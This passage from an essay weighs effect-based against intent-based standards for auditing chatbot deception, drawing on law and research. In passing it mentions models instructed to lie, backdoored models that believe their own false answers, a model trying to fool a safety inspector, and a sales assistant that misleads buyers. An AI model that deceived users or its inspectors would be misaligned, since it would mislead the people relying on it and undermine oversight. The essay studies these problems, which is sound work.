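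Thormann also describes an experiment by Yang, Sun and Buzsáki, who told models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. In models capable of lying, the internal patterns for true and false statements swapped places in the final layers when the models were told to lie. When the researchers replaced the activity from the lying condition with activity from the honest one, the models answered honestly. This is fairly good evidence that the replaced activity helps cause the lie. It doesn't show that a model chooses its words because it represents them as likely to fool a particular listener. Thormann suggests testing this by looking for such a representation while a model gives a deceptive answer, then disrupting it to see whether the model gets worse at deceiving.

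Nobody can reliably establish a model's intentions, but there can still be imperfect evidence of them, and courts routinely infer what people intended from what they did. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They don't think this requires treating the system as a legal person.

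Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think the law can usually avoid inquiring into an AI program's intent. They compare the program to an agent that acts for someone else and creates risks but has no intentions. In such cases, the law can already treat an actor as having intended the foreseeable consequences of his acts, or hold him to a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care, whatever he was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would use both approaches and hold responsible the people and companies that design, train and use the program.

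Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a speaker's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must show that he understood how others would take his words. Otherwise, people might censor themselves for fear of making a threat by accident. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be scared into censoring itself.

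If every misleading answer risked liability, a developer might train its chatbot to refuse medical questions, and users would lose correct answers along with false ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attempts to minimise manipulation could also make AI systems less useful. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' rights don't normally change the standard of liability, but this doesn't show how much useful information users would lose under a stricter rule.

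They also don't propose judging companies by effects alone. For false accusations by chatbots, they want developers to be liable if they were negligent, as with a badly designed product, so a careful developer might not be liable for a rare hallucination. But they think nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program. Section 5 already ignores a human salesman's intentions, so under that principle the same rule would apply to the shopping assistant.

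### Tarsney's test

Uncertainty about models' minds is a poor reason to prefer an effect standard if likelihood to mislead is just as hard to establish as intent. Part of the difficulty is that someone has to imagine a reasonable consumer. Tarsney offers a definition that doesn't need one. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been shown all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think about it.

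For a yes-or-no question, let $p_0$ be how likely she thinks a claim is before she reads the statement, $p_1$ how likely she thinks it is afterwards, and $q$ the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement is deceptive if it tends to make

$$|p_1 - q| > |p_0 - q|$$

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that an adult can safely take 6 grams of paracetamol in a day. She asks a chatbot, which says yes, and she becomes 85% sure. If she read the packet and the medical guidance, she would put the chance at 2%. The chatbot's answer has moved her from 28 percentage points away from that informed view to 83.

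The test can also catch overconfidence in a true claim. If the evidence would leave a listener 60% sure that a treatment works, and a chatbot moves her from 50% to 95%, the chatbot has misled her even if the treatment works.

Tarsney compares what listeners believe with what they themselves would believe if fully informed, because he doesn't want AI systems to manage people's beliefs for their own good. A chatbot might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that the vaccine is generally safe. Under Tarsney's test, this concealment is deceptive if a listener would have been more doubtful after seeing all the evidence, even if her doubts would have been unreasonable.

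Under Tarsney's test, a true statement can be deceptive, because Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason well under semi-ideal conditions. Suppose a man would read all the medical guidance and still believe that no dose of paracetamol can hurt him. A chatbot that persuades him of the correct limit has deceived him under the test, because it has moved him away from the view he would endorse. The FTC's test avoids this result because it compares what consumers believe with the facts. Tarsney's approach depends on trusting people who see both sides of an argument to respond reasonably, or at least not disastrously.

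The test is also broader than Section 5 because it has no materiality requirement, and it covers selective marketing that people tolerate from one another. Tarsney defends stricter standards for AI partly because AI can write personalised messages for millions of people, who lack the intuitive understanding of its psychology that would help them spot deception. He says he trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards.

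Applying the test directly would mean measuring people's beliefs before and after they used a system, then again after they had studied the subject. Tarsney calls this "not remotely realistic to do at scale", since testing each model would take thousands of hours and companies can cheaply make many variants. He would instead train "defensive systems" to flag misleading AI-generated statements and add missing context. He would also require AI-generated content to identify the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. He accepts that developers must solve hallucination first, because a defensive system that hallucinated would itself mislead people. A defensive system would also be a model judging transcripts, and models given that task often disagree with one another.

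Effects are therefore hard to measure too, but mainly because of the cost. With more money, researchers could survey more people and study more answers. To get better evidence about intentions, they would also have to agree on what counts as an intention in a machine, and more funding wouldn't settle that.

### Mistakes, failed lies and warnings

Even someone who accepts all this may dislike that the label would cover both errors and strategies. People usually distinguish deceiving someone from misleading them by accident, as Steffi misled Paul about the philosophy talk. Thormann objects that Tarsney's definition does not make this distinction.

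Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not the act of deceiving. English allows this distinction, since an advertisement can be deceptive even if nobody at the company is a deceiver. But readers of a headline that a chatbot "deceived users in 7% of conversations" would probably think of plots, even if most of those conversations involved wrong drug doses.

An effect standard would also leave out lies that nobody believes. A developer would want to know about a model's failed attempt to fool a safety inspector before a later version gets better at it. The developer can record such attempts under another name, but it then needs a second measure alongside the effect standard.

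Blanket warnings create a different problem, because a company can lower its deception score by making users doubt everything. Suppose a chatbot gives 980 correct answers and 20 false ones, each to a different user, and users believe 90% of both kinds. It misleads 18 people and correctly informs 882. The company then adds a warning that cuts belief in both kinds to 60%. The chatbot now misleads 12 people, six fewer than before, so its score falls by a third. But it correctly informs only 588, which is 294 fewer.

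These numbers are invented, but any measure that counts only false beliefs will have this flaw. An auditor could fix it by also reporting how many correct answers people believe. Tarsney's distances would also reflect the loss if the auditor compared each answer with and without the warning. Ayres and Balkin suggest following product-liability law, where a warning alone doesn't excuse a careless design.

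### Who decides what is true

Someone has to know the truth to call a belief false. Jones and Bergen admit this is a weakness of their broad definition, since the accepted answers to many questions have changed over time or are still in dispute, and researchers have their own biases. When a government agency decides which beliefs are false, this is also a free speech problem.

Tarsney's test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. No official has to announce the right answer, but somebody must still decide which records are relevant and show them to people. This is easy when the question is about a drug dose, but when it is about the causes of a war, the choice of records could determine the result.

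Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, doubt that accuracy is a good target. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate system can do more harm because people stop checking what it tells them. Suppose a developer cuts its chatbot's error rate from 4% to 2%, but users come to trust it more, and the share who believe a false answer rises from 30% to 70%. The share of conversations that mislead someone then rises from 1.2% to 1.4%. Li and colleagues argue mainly from theory, so it is unclear how often this happens.

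If they are right, their argument counts more against accuracy targets than against an effect standard, which considers how many people believe the errors as well as how many errors there are. They also count subtler faults as hallucinations, which is a bigger problem for the standard. One is the "consensus illusion", where an answer presents one view as if everyone shared it. This can mislead people, but an auditor would have to decide how much expert disagreement an honest answer must mention.

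### Two labels

Many of these objections are to using one word for two things, so auditors could use two labels instead. They would call an output "misleading" if it met the effect standard, and "intentionally deceptive" if there was also good evidence of an attempt to mislead. Jones and Bergen already draw a similar distinction between deception and strategic deception. Thormann, too, presents strategic deception as a concept researchers need in addition to behavioural definitions such as Tarsney's.

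The law often uses intent in this way, to decide how serious a violation is once it has been established. In copyright, as Ayres and Balkin describe, a person can infringe without intending to, but a court can award statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. Knowledge has a similar role when the FTC seeks penalties.

All three shopping assistants would then be labeled "misleading" for the car-seat reply, and only the selling assistant would also get the more serious label. A regulator could act on the first label without waiting for a theory of machine minds, while safety researchers could concentrate on the second. A developer could no longer use a low rate of lying to hide a large number of hallucinations.

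However, the copyright model doesn't cover one important case, a lie that fools nobody. If intent only makes a misleading output more serious, such a lie is left out of the report. An auditor who wants to include it must be able to label an output "intentionally deceptive" even if it misled nobody.

Anyone using the label would also have to specify whose intention it refers to. Some of the backdoored models that Asad and colleagues tested seemed to believe their own false answers. If a retailer deliberately built an assistant like that, an auditor who looked only inside the model would report an honest mistake.

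Companies would have a reason not to look for evidence of intent, because "misleading" sounds much better without a finding of intent. Auditors could discourage this by reporting "intent not tested" unless the developer had let them compare the model's answers with and without an incentive to mislead. The auditors' terms could also be confused with legal ones, since outputs they called merely misleading could be deceptive under Section 5. The FTC might then be suing a company for deception while the company truthfully advertised that its chatbot was never intentionally deceptive.

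Using two labels still means giving a yes-or-no answer about something that comes in degrees. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) first sets a minimum condition: the system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. He then describes any system that meets it along five dimensions: how skilled it is, how it learns, how inclined it is to deceive, how explicit its internal representations are, and how much it knows about its situation. This would tell a safety researcher far more than a label could. But the guessing assistant may never meet the minimum condition, even though the parent would still have bought the car seat, because nothing suggests that the assistant produces false beliefs to achieve a goal.
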